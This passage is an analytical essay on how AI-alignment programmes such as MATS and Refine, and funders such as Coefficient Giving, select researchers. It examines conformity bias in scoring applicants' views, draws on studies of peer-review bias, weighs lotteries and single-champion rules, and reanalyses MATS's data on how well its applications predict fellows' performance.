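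Candidates can also find out what an assessor thinks. Suppose half of the poor candidates have read the assessor's blog and repeat its conclusions, while good candidates still answer for themselves. Poor candidates now agree with the assessor 75% of the time and good ones 74% of the time. Agreement no longer helps the assessor tell them apart, even though the assessor is right 90% of the time.

### How MATS scored opinions about AI risk

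MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants to order a set of AI risks and scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides 2,199 applicants into fifths by this score. The last column below is calculated from the two before it, on the assumption that every applicant whom a stream ranked had first advanced with a stream.

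| Match with the reference ordering | Average score | Went further with a stream | Ranked by a stream | Ranked, among those who went further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Second | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% | 29% |
| Third | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% | 32% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% | 39% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% | 49% |

Streams ranked applicants in the top fifth of scores four times as often as those in the bottom fifth. MATS concludes that most of this effect came from the earlier stages, because low scorers were less likely to reach mentors. But mentors' own choices seem to have mattered about as much. High scorers were twice as likely as low scorers to go further with a stream, and among those who did, they were again twice as likely to make a mentor's list. The score's AUC was 0.646 for all applicants and 0.612 for the 791 who applied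 to empirical streams, so it predicted only slightly less well once the weaker applicants had gone.

One explanation is that an applicant can't rank risks sensibly without knowing how each might come about and how much others are already doing about it. Nanda counts this strategic picture as part of research taste, and someone who has it should choose better problems.

The other explanation is conformity. Mentors and whoever wrote the reference ordering belong to the same small field and probably share many opinions. An applicant who has absorbed those opinions will score well on the question and sound sensible in an interview, whether or not the opinions are correct.

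The score doesn't seem to measure only time spent around the field. The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant listed predicted almost nothing (AUC 0.525), and years of involvement predicted only a little more (0.597). But a person can pick up a community's opinions in a week of reading, so these figures don't rule out conformity. Careful, able applicants may also have done better on every part of the application, including this one.

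A single score can't distinguish a lack of knowledge from informed disagreement. Suppose an applicant ranks biological attacks that use AI first and loss of control over AI third, and the reference ranking reverses them. The applicant loses the same number of points whether they guessed or spent a year studying the subject and have a good argument. MATS could learn more by asking mentors to rank the risks too. If mentors who disagree with the reference still prefer applicants who match it, the score is probably measuring knowledge. If they prefer applicants who match their own ranking, the score is probably measuring agreement.

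Comparing the scores with fellows' later ratings would be less conclusive. MATS asks mentors to rate fellows on four things, including alignment with the programme's mission, so a mentor's approval of a fellow's views could affect both the scores and the later ratings.

MATS recommends keeping the question as an easy and effective screen. Using it as a cut-off to reject the lowest fifth would have removed about 17 of the 189 people whom streams ranked. If the conformity explanation is even partly right, some of those 17 had thought about the risks and reached an unusual conclusion.

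### Different mentors want different things

An applicant's chances also depend on which group of mentors judges them. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how much five qualities, as scored by language models, affected applicants' chances with three groups of streams. The table converts those estimates into how much the odds of a place on some mentor's list change when an applicant scores one standard deviation higher on one quality and the same on the other four.

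| Quality | Interpretability | Dangerous capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills | × 2.2 | × 1.1 | × 1.3 |
| Machine learning engineering | × 1.3 | × 1.4 | × 1.3 |
| Software engineering | × 1.1 | × 1.2 | × 1.6 |
| Mathematics | × 3.2 | × 0.9 | × 1.2 |
| Soft skills | × 1.2 | × 0.7 | × 1.6 |

Stronger mathematical skills more than tripled an applicant's odds with interpretability mentors but made little difference with other mentors. Better soft skills improved the odds with control and oversight mentors but lowered them with evaluation mentors. The commentary describes oversight mentors as strongly averse to mathematics, but the figures contradict this.

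Each group ranked only 41 to 60 people and the analysis gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise. The difference in mathematics is large enough to take seriously, but it isn't necessarily a bias. Interpretability may need more mathematics than designing evaluations does, or mentors may overvalue whatever they are good at. These figures would look the same in either case. A rejection from one group is therefore weak evidence about an applicant's chances with another.

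MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* offers two explanations for mentors whose choices depart from the central score: they see something in applicants that the score misses, or they choose more or less at random. Viewpoint bias is a third possibility. A mentor who picks people with similar opinions would choose consistently from year to year, and so would seem to see something the score misses.

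### The complaint about Coefficient Giving

Some researchers concentrate on what they call the hard parts of alignment, roughly the problems they expect to remain when AI systems are far more capable than people. One of them publicly criticised Coefficient Giving and then had three calls with its staff. The critic came away believing that the funder can support the work these researchers consider useful but mostly doesn't, because most of its grantmakers lack their detailed technical picture of why alignment is difficult and what a solution would have to do.

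The funder's own staff have made statements consistent with this. A colleague of Jake Mendel's wrote that without him the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knows those areas much less well. Mendel tells researchers that if the team isn't funding work they care about, the team may well lack the time to think about that work or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. So what an investigator knows seems to limit what gets funded, at least in areas that few investigators understand.

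This doesn't mean the critic's models are correct, and the critic concedes that several grantmakers, including Mendel, already understand a fair amount of the picture. Most people who hold these models are not very good at describing mainstream empirical research in terms its supporters would accept, so grantmakers who talk to them probably get frustrated and give their views too little weight. Most people who explain their views to a funder are also asking it for money, which gives the funder a reason to discount what they say.

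The critic sent Coefficient Giving a list of about ten people who would make good grantmakers. They may well have excellent judgment, but the critic seems to have chosen them largely because they hold models the critic considers right. If investigators are too quick to trust people who agree with them, the list could have the same fault. In terms of the earlier table, each side thinks that it is right about 90% of the time and that the other side is close to guessing.

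### What studies of reviewers have found

Travis and Collins observed committees awarding grants for Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council. In 1991 they argued that favouring people who share one's scientific views, a bias they called cognitive particularism, matters more than the favouritism towards friends and famous universities that critics of peer review usually complain about. They thought ordinary cronyism would have little effect on the overall direction of science, whereas cognitive particularism can decide which ideas get funded.

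*The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) quotes remarks that Travis and Collins recorded from physics committees. One member dismissed a set of referees as a club that was behind the times. Another asked for more reports on a proposal because all its referees "belonged to a mutual admiration society". These remarks are evidence that the bias exists and that committee members sometimes notice and correct for it, but they don't show how many decisions it changed.

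Michèle Lamont's 2009 study of funding panels in the social sciences and humanities has similar examples. One panellist liked a project on food that others didn't, and suspected this was because it resonated with their own life. The panellist said excellence is in some ways "what looks most like you". Another was keen on dance and found a proposal about dance very good. In 81 interviews, Lamont and two colleagues found that panellists thought a fair judge should apply the standards of the proposal's discipline rather than those of the judge's own. But according to University Affairs' *Peering behind the curtain of peer review*, Lamont considers emotion essential to evaluation, since panellists have to say what is exciting about a proposal.

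#### Better informed and more biased

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tried to measure the benefit and the harm of using reviewers who are close to an applicant's work. In an earlier version, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health with the committees that judged them, and treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years.

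Good scientists get cited more, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants who were considered at the same meeting and had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones, though their scientific qualifications are similar. To judge the quality of rejected applications, Li looked for papers the applicants published on the same topic soon afterwards. This was possible because applicants had often nearly finished the research before applying.

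Teplitskiy and colleagues report from the published version that each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 2.2%, which would take a 20% chance to about 20.4%. But close reviewers were also better at telling good applications from bad ones in their own area. Li estimates that excluding them would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

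This is good evidence that a competent assessor's preferences contain information, but both effects are small, and Li describes the advantage of expertise over bias as weak. Li also measures quality mainly by later citations, which come largely from the same research community as the reviewers. If that whole community overrates a topic, papers on the topic will collect citations and the reviewers will appear well informed.

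#### When closeness makes reviewers harsher

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 short proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The reviewers worked separately and didn't know who had written the proposals. Boudreau and colleagues measured how far each proposal's subject was from the reviewer's own publications by comparing the subject keywords that librarians had assigned to both.

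Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. The closest reviewers scored proposals about 0.9 points lower than the most distant reviewers did, after adjusting for how generous each reviewer was. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more problems, while the merits of a proposal are plain to everyone. The pattern didn't fit the idea that reviewers were protecting their own interests. Relying on only the closest experts would have moved proposals by an average of more than 30 places in a ranking of 150.

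The same thing could happen in alignment. If an interpretability specialist scores one applicant and a generalist scores another, the specialist's applicant may score a point lower because the specialist knows more about the area. This might also help explain why MATS's advisors, half of whom worked on interpretability, accepted a smaller share of mentor applicants from that area than from any other.

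Boudreau and colleagues also found that a little novelty raised a proposal's scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored badly. They measured novelty by how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Reviewers close to the topic were no more forgiving than the others. The estimated gap between the least and most novel proposals was 2.7 points. This figure is less reliable than the one for distance, because nobody can assign novelty at random and it comes from a subset of 689 scores. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that very novel proposals may have worse prospects on average. If so, the reviewers were right to be wary, though a funder looking for a few big successes might still want the risk.

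#### Kindness towards one's own school

Teplitskiy and colleagues examined reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal tells reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid, so opinions about which questions are interesting should matter little. Reviewers could see the authors' names. The researchers converted the reviewers' recommendations to a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept).

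Among reviewers of the same manuscript, those who had written a paper with one of its authors scored it 0.14 points higher than those who had written only with an author's co-author. This second group scored it 0.09 points higher than more distant reviewers. The study estimated that past co-authors recommended rejection 7.1% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the most distant reviewers.

Friendship could explain why co-authors were kind, but it explains the second gap less convincingly, since a co-author's co-author may be a stranger and has little to gain. Teplitskiy and colleagues think the better explanation is schools of thought, groups of scientists who share assumptions about what counts as sound work. They can't tell whether close reviewers were too lenient or distant ones too harsh. More than half of the total gap is also between co-authors and the next-closest reviewers, where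 favouritism remains possible. Closeness accounted for less than 1% of the differences between reviewers of the same manuscript.

These results seem to conflict with those of Boudreau and colleagues, possibly because the two studies measured different kinds of closeness. People who share a topic may belong to rival schools, and they know where to look for weak points in each other's work. People who share co-authors have more often learned the same methods and trust the same kinds of evidence. This explanation is a guess, since no study here varied both topic and school. The medical reviewers also didn't know whose work they were reading. Assessors in alignment usually know the applicant's name and often the applicant's mentor, so their situation is more like the one at *PLOS ONE*.

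### Why small biases can matter

The total gap at *PLOS ONE* was 0.23 points, or about 0.27 standard deviations. A gap of this size has a proportionally larger effect when few people succeed. Suppose a programme accepts the top 5% of applicants and scores follow a bell curve. If one group gets a bonus of 0.27 standard deviations, about 8.5% of its members will reach the same cutoff, although they are no better than anyone else. At a journal that accepts half of all submissions, the same bonus would raise acceptance from 50% to 61%.

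Assessors' tendency to favour people like themselves, called homophily, can also have a growing effect if the people they select become the next assessors. Suppose 60% of assessors belong to one school and 40% to another, and each assessor accepts 8.5% of applicants from their own school and 5% from the other. If new applicants and assessors always have the same mix of opinions as the last group selected, the larger school's share grows from 60% to 78% in five rounds, even if neither school has better ideas. Real fields get new opinions from outside and from failed experiments, so the drift would probably be slower. But alignment has few mentors and funders, and many of its mentors were once fellows.

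Li's estimate of a 3% benefit from close reviewers doesn't include the ways people change their behaviour when they expect bias. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Love quotes Li's warning that researchers who expect a funder to be biased against their field may put less effort into their research and their applications. Others may never enter a field that seems to favour insiders. An applicant to an alignment programme has an easier option, which is to find out what the mentors believe and repeat it to them.

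## Ways to reward judgment without requiring agreement

Applicants have less reason to repeat a mentor's beliefs if the mentor grades something other than the conclusion. New questions can help, but changing who grades the answers may matter more. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviewed 52 experiments on how scientists judge one another's work. Many changes that journals and funders tried affected how reviewers or authors behaved but had little effect on the judgments, which depended mainly on who the reviewers were and what they knew.

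### Asking for more than a conclusion

The simplest change is for assessors to score a candidate's reasoning before they see the conclusion. The candidate explains on one page what is uncertain, what evidence would settle it and what resources it would take to get that evidence, then gives a recommendation on a separate page. Some journals do something similar when they accept a study based on its question and methods before anyone has the results.

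Scoring a candidate's reasoning before reading the recommendation takes almost no extra effort, but the reasoning often reveals the recommendation, and Boudreau's findings suggest that a new form won't change many judgments by itself. The method may be most useful as a check on the assessor, who should have to explain why a candidate's score dropped sharply after they read the recommendation.

Another option is to ask candidates for the best case for an approach they reject, then ask two people who favour that approach whether they would accept the description as their own. The economist Bryan Caplan calls a similar exercise an ideological Turing test. Unlike MATS's risk-ranking score, it can distinguish someone who rejects interpretability after studying it from someone who has barely read about it. It takes two researchers' time for every candidate, so it suits a shortlist better than a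 pool of 2,000. It works best in conversation, because a language model can write a persuasive case for almost anything. A candidate can also describe both sides perfectly and still choose bad projects.

Assessors can also ask for forecasts. They describe some finished but unpublished experiments, and the candidate gives the probability of each result. If the candidate gives a result probability *p*, the penalty (known as the Brier score) is:

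(1 − *p*)² if the result occurs, and *p*² if it doesn't

Candidates do best under this rule by giving their honest estimates. A candidate who thinks a result is 70% likely can expect an average penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

When candidates are scored on how well they predict experimental results, the assessor's opinions can influence which experiments are chosen, but not the scores. The main drawback is the number of experiments needed. Suppose one candidate can predict 70% of yes-or-no results correctly and another can predict 60%. After 20 questions, there is about a 75% chance that the better forecaster is ahead, and it takes 100 questions to raise this to 93%. Forecasting is also only part of taste, since someone could correctly predict the results of experiments that weren't worth running.

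### A proposal the assessor thinks is mistaken

Suppose Ruth and Sam apply for the same job with almost identical proposals. Each wants to spend six months training very small language models to find out how models acquire goals their developers didn't intend. The assessor thinks this is a mistake, because small models are too simple to reveal much about large ones. That opinion doesn't help the assessor choose between them, so the assessor asks them both some questions.

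| Question | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| What does the plan depend on most? | Goals forming in the same way in small and large models | Getting enough computing time |
| What would a good critic say? | Small models may pick up the wrong goal only because they can't represent the right one | Critics prefer large models because they attract more attention |
| What would you do first? | Run one experiment at three model sizes, which takes two weeks | Train the full set of small models, which takes four months |
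| What would make you stop? | The effect shrinking steadily as the models grow | Nothing yet, since a better training method might fix any problem |
| What would be left if you were wrong? | Evidence that other groups should stop relying on small models | Experience of training models |

Ruth has stated the assessor's own objection more precisely than the assessor did, and she has an easy way to test it. She and the assessor can also record forecasts. If Ruth gives a 60% chance that the effect will hold at all three sizes and the assessor gives 20%, then if it does hold, Ruth's squared-error penalty will be 0.16 and the assessor's will be 0.64. Sam may be right about small models, but his answers give the assessor little reason to expect him to be right about the next question.

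Asking candidates what they have changed their minds about also helps. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, keeps a public list of mistakes. One entry describes how Turner spent thousands of hours proving theorems about AI agents trained by reward before realising that such agents won't necessarily try to maximise reward. Few junior candidates will have made a mistake that took so much time, but they can describe a smaller one and the evidence that changed their minds.

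An employer can hire Ruth without approving her six-month plan, because the job will include many other projects. A funder would be paying mainly for that plan, so it might fund two weeks of work on the first experiment and then decide whether to fund the rest.

### Rival panels and single champions

A panel of reviewers with rival research approaches makes it harder for one set of opinions to dominate the decision. For example, an interpretability researcher, a theorist, and someone who thinks both approaches are overrated could judge the same shortlist.

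The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, has had the same applications judged by an ordinary panel and by the applicants themselves, who scored one another's proposals in a process called distributed peer review. Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025), in *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding*, report that both groups gave priority to originality and weighted the other criteria similarly, yet chose different winners. So the choice of reviewers can matter even when they share criteria, though some of the difference was probably due to chance. In *Distributed Peer Review*, Stafford, one of the researchers, calls selection for funding fundamentally unstable.

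Averaging a mixed panel's scores favours people nobody objects to over those who divide the panel. The Long-Term Future Fund's old cut-off could have the same effect. Discussion may not solve this problem, since it didn't raise overall agreement in the TASTE study. MATS made some room for divisive candidates by accepting some mentors with middling average scores.

A single-champion rule lets one enthusiastic assessor select a candidate whom the others dislike. Science funders call this a wildcard or golden ticket, and usually give each reviewer one per funding round. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, distinguishes two versions. Reviewers who must use the ticket before hearing other opinions may waste it on a proposal that would have won anyway. Those who can wait until after the discussion avoid this, but may be discouraged from using it when they learn that everyone else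 dislikes their choice.

According to CFA's *A study of the influence of blind peer review*, reviewers for the Danish Villum Foundation's programme for unorthodox research work independently, don't know who the applicants are, and can each choose one application regardless of the other scores. Reviewers must give a written reason for this choice, which the review form calls a "decisive vote" (Villum Fonden, 2022).

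There is little evidence yet that such rules find better research. Few projects win only because of a ticket, so Feliciani expects it to take many years to collect enough cases. The rule also lets one person's biases decide a grant, and a champion may back someone because they agree with each other. Asking champions to explain why they expect the others to object should help, as should limiting the number of tickets. If ten reviewers have one ticket each and the funder makes 20 grants, champions could decide half of them.

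A Manifund regrantor or an SFF recommender can already support an alignment project that others would reject. Giving one person this discretion is harder when an employer has only one job to fill.

### Lotteries above a threshold

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak applications and the funder chooses at random among some or all of the rest. This suits reviewers' abilities, since Boudreau also concludes that they filter out weak work more reliably than they rank good work.

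In 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation added a lottery to a programme that gave up to €120,000 for risky projects. According to Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, staff shortlisted 80 to 120 anonymous applications per round, and a jury decided which were good enough to fund and picked the best 15 to 20. The foundation then put every fundable application into a drum and drew the same number.

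In both groups, 60% of projects led to publications. The foundation takes this as evidence that the lottery didn't reduce quality, but the comparison is crude because it counts a minor paper and a breakthrough equally. It is also imprecise, because if each group had 70 projects, the true publication rates could easily have differed by 15 percentage points. Still, the jury's favourites showed no sign of doing better.

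Austria's main science funder uses a lottery in its *1000 Ideas* programme, which gives small grants for speculative research. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) found in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* that under the lottery, applicants' past citations mattered less to who got funded and the novelty of their work mattered more. A fair draw can't favour novelty, so the most likely explanation is that the lottery prevents a jury's final ranking from counting against novel work.

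Citations also varied more among the programme's projects than among conventional grants, as a funder hoping for a few big successes would want. The lottery may not be the reason, because the programme also hides applicants' names, makes smaller grants and tells applicants that failure is acceptable. In the evaluation, about a fifth of grant-holders said their original approach had failed, while Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* puts the share at about a quarter.

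Lotteries may also change who applies. The British Academy began using one for small research grants in 2022, and applications rose by about 70%, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 17% of awards, up from 11%, but their share of applications had also risen, from 13% to 19%, so the draw itself seems to explain little of the increase in their share of awards. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how the research will turn out.

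*Lottery before peer review* (2025) tested holding a draw first, so that reviewers read only the applications drawn, and estimated that this cost 68% less than conventional review. Drawing first seems a poor choice for alignment programmes looking for a few exceptional people, because a draw that keeps a quarter of applicants will exclude about three-quarters of the exceptional ones.

A draw at the end also creates a fair comparison group. If MATS had 20 places and 40 applicants it couldn't separate, it could draw lots and later compare the winners with the losers to find out what the fellowship had added. Researchers used a New Zealand health funder's lottery this way, following 88 people for an average of 3.8 years. According to HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, the results on later research output were inconclusive. A fellowship would probably need to pool several cohorts to learn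 much.

A lottery doesn't remove viewpoint bias from the threshold, however. An applicant whom reviewers reject for holding the wrong opinions never reaches the drum.

### Refine's search for unusual researchers

Refine was a three-month programme in 2022 that tried to select for different ways of thinking about alignment. Adam Shimi ran it at Conjecture, an AI company in London, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi argued that no existing approach seemed likely to solve alignment, and that newcomers who learned from established mentors also absorbed the mentors' way of seeing the problem.

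Shimi looked first for resourcefulness, then for access to strange ideas, and only then for an understanding of alignment. The five participants spent two weeks on topics such as the history and philosophy of science, then ten weeks developing their own ideas. Shimi mentored them as a generalist rather than recruiting them to an existing project. For each idea, they discussed its assumptions, its limits and what might be useful about it even if it was wrong. That last topic resembles the question that Ruth answered better than Sam.

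Five established alignment researchers agreed to say whether some of the results excited them. This was an odd test for a programme meant to produce people unlike them, since an unfamiliar idea might not have excited them.

Shimi wanted Refine to produce researchers with radically different agendas. By that standard, Conjecture's retrospective *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) scores the programme 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were fairly close to existing approaches. One was still working out a direction, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more first. All five said they would highly recommend the programme.

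Shimi blamed the recruitment first. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups where people already discussed alignment, so it was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. Shimi also thought the selection should have put more weight on whether people could generate their own ideas, work independently and change course after mistakes. In the retrospective, Shimi even questioned the program's aim, because training people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to someone else. Shimi did not plan a second cohort.

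Five people are too few to support strong conclusions. If the method produced a researcher of the intended kind one time in five, a group of five would still have a 33% chance of including none. Three months was also a short time in which to judge them. By late 2023, one participant, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, was on the founding team of Timaeus, a research group that several Manifund regrantors supported. In *Orthogonal*, another participant, Leake, announced a new organisation for theoretical alignment research, though it largely shared MIRI's view of AI risk. Some participants already knew the field well, so they might have done these things without Refine.

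### When variety means funding useless work

An assessor may reasonably object that some proposals are unusual because they are bad. In *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026) offer some support for concentrating money instead. They used the records of about 4,400 researchers to look for the funding rule with the highest average impact. Even when they allowed a lottery, the best rule funded only five people. They conclude that a funder who wants variety has to choose it as a separate goal.

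Their result depends heavily on how they measured impact. They multiplied each person's share of the money by a score for that person's later work, so the tenth million counted as much as the first. The score also used percentile ranks, which give a historic breakthrough little more credit than an excellent paper. Both choices make variety look less valuable than it probably is.

In alignment, variety is valuable mainly because similar projects may all fail for the same reason. Suppose a funder has already backed a mainstream project with a 20% chance of solving some problem. A second project of the same kind would raise the total chance to only 22%, because it shares most of the first one's assumptions. An unrelated project with probability *q* of success would raise it to:

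0.20 + 0.80*q*

The unrelated project is therefore the better choice if *q* is above 2.5%. An assessor who puts it at 1% should turn the project down, provided that estimate is reliable. But if one in ten of the projects this assessor dismisses is as promising as the mainstream one, the average chance is 2.9%, which is just enough to justify funding the project. If only one in twenty is that promising, the average is just under 2%, and the assessor should turn it down.

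Assessors can estimate their own error rate only if they keep a record of the proposals they dismissed and check what became of them. In the meantime, they can try to name a specific flaw in a proposal, such as an earlier experiment that ruled the idea out, and ask the candidate to respond. If the candidate has no answer, the proposal should be rejected, even if one reviewer champions it or the funder awards some grants by lottery. The case for rejection is much weaker if the assessor can say only that the approach seems unpromising.

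## How alignment programmes' selections have turned out

Few alignment organisations have published what became of the people they chose. MATS has published the most, because it can compare fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors gave them afterwards. Nearly all of this evidence covers people MATS admitted.

### Why the coding test didn't predict mentor ratings

As described in the opening section, CodeSignal scores predicted admission in three cohorts but did not predict mentor ratings. Range restriction could produce this pattern even if the test were useful. Applicants with low scores needed other strengths to get in, so fellows with high scores tend to be weaker in other areas.

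Suppose MATS admits the top tenth of applicants by an overall judgment that takes account of the coding score and much else. Then:

correlation among fellows = (*r* − *kab*) / √((1 − *ka*²)(1 − *kb*²))

Here *r* is the correlation between coding score and performance among all applicants, *a* is the correlation between coding score and the overall judgment, and *b* is the correlation between that judgment and performance. Selection reduces the variance of the overall judgment by a proportion *k*, which is 0.83 when a tenth of applicants get in. An *a* of 0.45 gives an admission AUC of about 0.75, close to MATS's figures of 0.70 to 0.78. The table assumes *b* is 0.5.

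| Correlation among all applicants | Expected correlation among fellows |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | −0.23 |
| 0.10 | −0.11 |
| 0.20 | +0.02 |
| 0.30 | +0.14 |

The three correlations MATS found (−0.11, −0.18 and +0.02) average −0.09, which would imply a correlation of about 0.12 among all applicants, so the test would be weakly useful. But if *b* is only 0.3, the same average implies a correlation of 0.03, and the test would be nearly useless. Nobody knows how good MATS's overall judgment was, so we can't tell from these data how useful the test is.

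Under the table's assumptions, the expected correlation among fellows would be only about 0.05 even if MATS had given the test exactly the right weight. The observed average is lower, which suggests that MATS gave the test too much weight, although the margin of error (about −0.23 to 0.05) just reaches 0.05.

The test may also measure a different skill from the ones fellows need. A programming test tells people what to build, whereas a fellow has to decide which experiment to build and whether its result means anything. Programming speed may also matter less once everyone is fast enough. MATS reports how the coding scores correlated with each of the four mentor ratings:

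| Mentor rating | Seventh cohort | Eighth | Ninth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain skill | −0.06 | −0.12 | +0.08 |
| Research execution | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| AI safety knowledge | −0.18 | −0.33 | +0.05 |
| Mission alignment | −0.29 | −0.33 | −0.14 |

The negative correlations probably reflect both selection and a difference in skills. A difference in skills alone should have left coding scores with little relation to mission alignment, so it looks like weaker programmers got in because they cared more about AI safety. But better programmers didn't get higher ratings for research execution either, where coding should help most, which suggests that the difference in skills also matters.

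The analysis gives a score of zero to anyone who cheated on the test, and MATS presumably rejected most of those people, so the AUCs for admission partly reflect cheating rather than ability.

### How much the whole application predicted

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the applicant's coding score, education and number of skills at each of three levels of experience. For the eighth and ninth cohorts, it adds reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety.

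MATS fitted its formula to the same fellows it used to measure the formula's accuracy. This overstates the accuracy, because a formula with many features will always fit some chance patterns. The last two columns below show estimates of the overstatement, assuming five features in the seventh cohort and nine in the others.

| Cohort | Fellows | Variation in ratings explained | Expected from meaningless features | Explained, after correction |
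|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| Eighth | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| Ninth | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

According to the commentary, applications explained less than 25% of the variation, but the table shows 25% or more for two of the three cohorts. The corrected figures are all below 25%, but MATS doesn't mention making a correction. The sample sizes are also uncertain, because MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* lists only 37 and 58 fellows for the first two cohorts.

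Most of the useful information seems to have come from the reviewers. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the reviewers' four scores alone explained 16% of the variation among 86 fellows in the eighth cohort and 18% among 59 in the ninth. Both figures fall to about 12% after the same correction, equivalent to a correlation of 0.35, which is respectable given that the fellows had already passed a demanding selection.

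Automated counts of skills did much worse. A language model read each fellow's application materials and sorted their skills into "familiar", "applied" and "expert". The three counts explained 5% and 6% of the variation in performance in the two cohorts, compared with about 4% and 5% for meaningless features. MATS rightly calls this comparison unfair to its summer 2026 system, which also turns the evidence into more detailed scores. But MATS hadn't run the full system on earlier applicants, so it replaced the human scores without knowing whether the new ones predicted performance as well as the old ones did.

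### Publications and an outside test

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for predicting which fellows would publish. MATS calls this moderate evidence but warns that it fitted and tested the prediction formula on the same people.

That warning should probably be much stronger. In the ninth cohort, 13 of 87 fellows had published and the AUC was 0.753. By a rough calculation, nine meaningless features would typically produce an AUC of about 0.75 in a group like that. In the seventh cohort, which had only 26 fellows, the AUC was 0.757, and five meaningless features would typically produce about 0.78. These results are therefore almost no evidence that applications predict publication. MATS could check whether they do by fitting the formula to one cohort and testing it on the next.

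The analysis also assigns people who attended more than one programme to the latest one, so its figures for the sixth to eighth cohorts seem to leave out fellows who stayed for an extension. They were probably among the most promising, and a larger share of them published. In the sixth cohort, 94% of those who apparently stayed published, compared with 62% of those who didn't, though staying also gave people more time to write.

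Much of the difference between cohorts also comes from how long they had to publish. Only 14% of the ninth cohort had published, but they had had about six months, compared with about two years for the sixth.

The composite score had almost no correlation with the five-hour engineering test run by Anthropic and OpenAI, as described in the section on work tests. Among the same 87 people, who had already passed several rounds of selection, MATS found a correlation of only 0.15 (margin of error −0.08 to 0.36) between that test and its own coding test, although both measure broadly technical ability.

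### What the mentor ratings measure

Mentors don't rate taste. One general factor, possibly a halo effect, accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings they do give, but they still seem to distinguish at least two qualities. The second factor accounts for 21% to 23% of the variation, not the 10–15% given in the commentary. If every pair of ratings were equally correlated, it would account for only 10% to 13%, as would each of the other two. One quality may be technical ability and the other commitment to AI safety, since coding scores in the eighth cohort had much more negative correlations with safety knowledge and mission alignment than with the two technical ratings. MATS therefore goes too far in concluding that predicting the average rating is essentially the same as predicting any one of the four.

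MATS could test for a halo effect by having different people rate different abilities. For example, a mentor could rate a fellow's execution, while a research manager who hadn't seen the mentor's scores rated the fellow's knowledge of AI safety. If the two ratings were still closely related, the abilities would probably overlap. For some fellows, MATS also averages more than one evaluation. Publishing how well those evaluations agree would show how much a rating depends on who gives it.

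Fellows also write research plans, which separate reviewers score. A plan should reveal more about someone's choice of problem than a rating for execution does. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that plan scores correlated only weakly with mentor ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts) and hardly at all with whether fellows published. MATS suggests treating mentor ratings as the better measure of success. They may well be, since mentors see months of work, but the weak correlation doesn't establish which measure is wrong. An assessor who selected for good plans could choose quite different fellows from one who selected for high mentor ratings.

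Mentor ratings have been fairly stable over time, as MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports:

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating out of 10 | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Seventh | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Eighth | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Ninth | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

MATS added some central review for the ninth cohort and sees no clear jump in quality. But mentors' ratings rose from the eighth cohort by more than chance would usually produce, so central review may have helped a little. The mentors also changed, and the rise could equally be due to more generous mentors. Oliver Habryka has argued that ratings could go up simply because more mentors now want machine learning skill above all, which MATS has become good at finding.

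Stable ratings wouldn't prove that quality had stayed the same either, because mentors may compare each fellow with others they have supervised recently. The average could then stay near 7 even if the fellows' quality rose or fell considerably.

### What became of the grants

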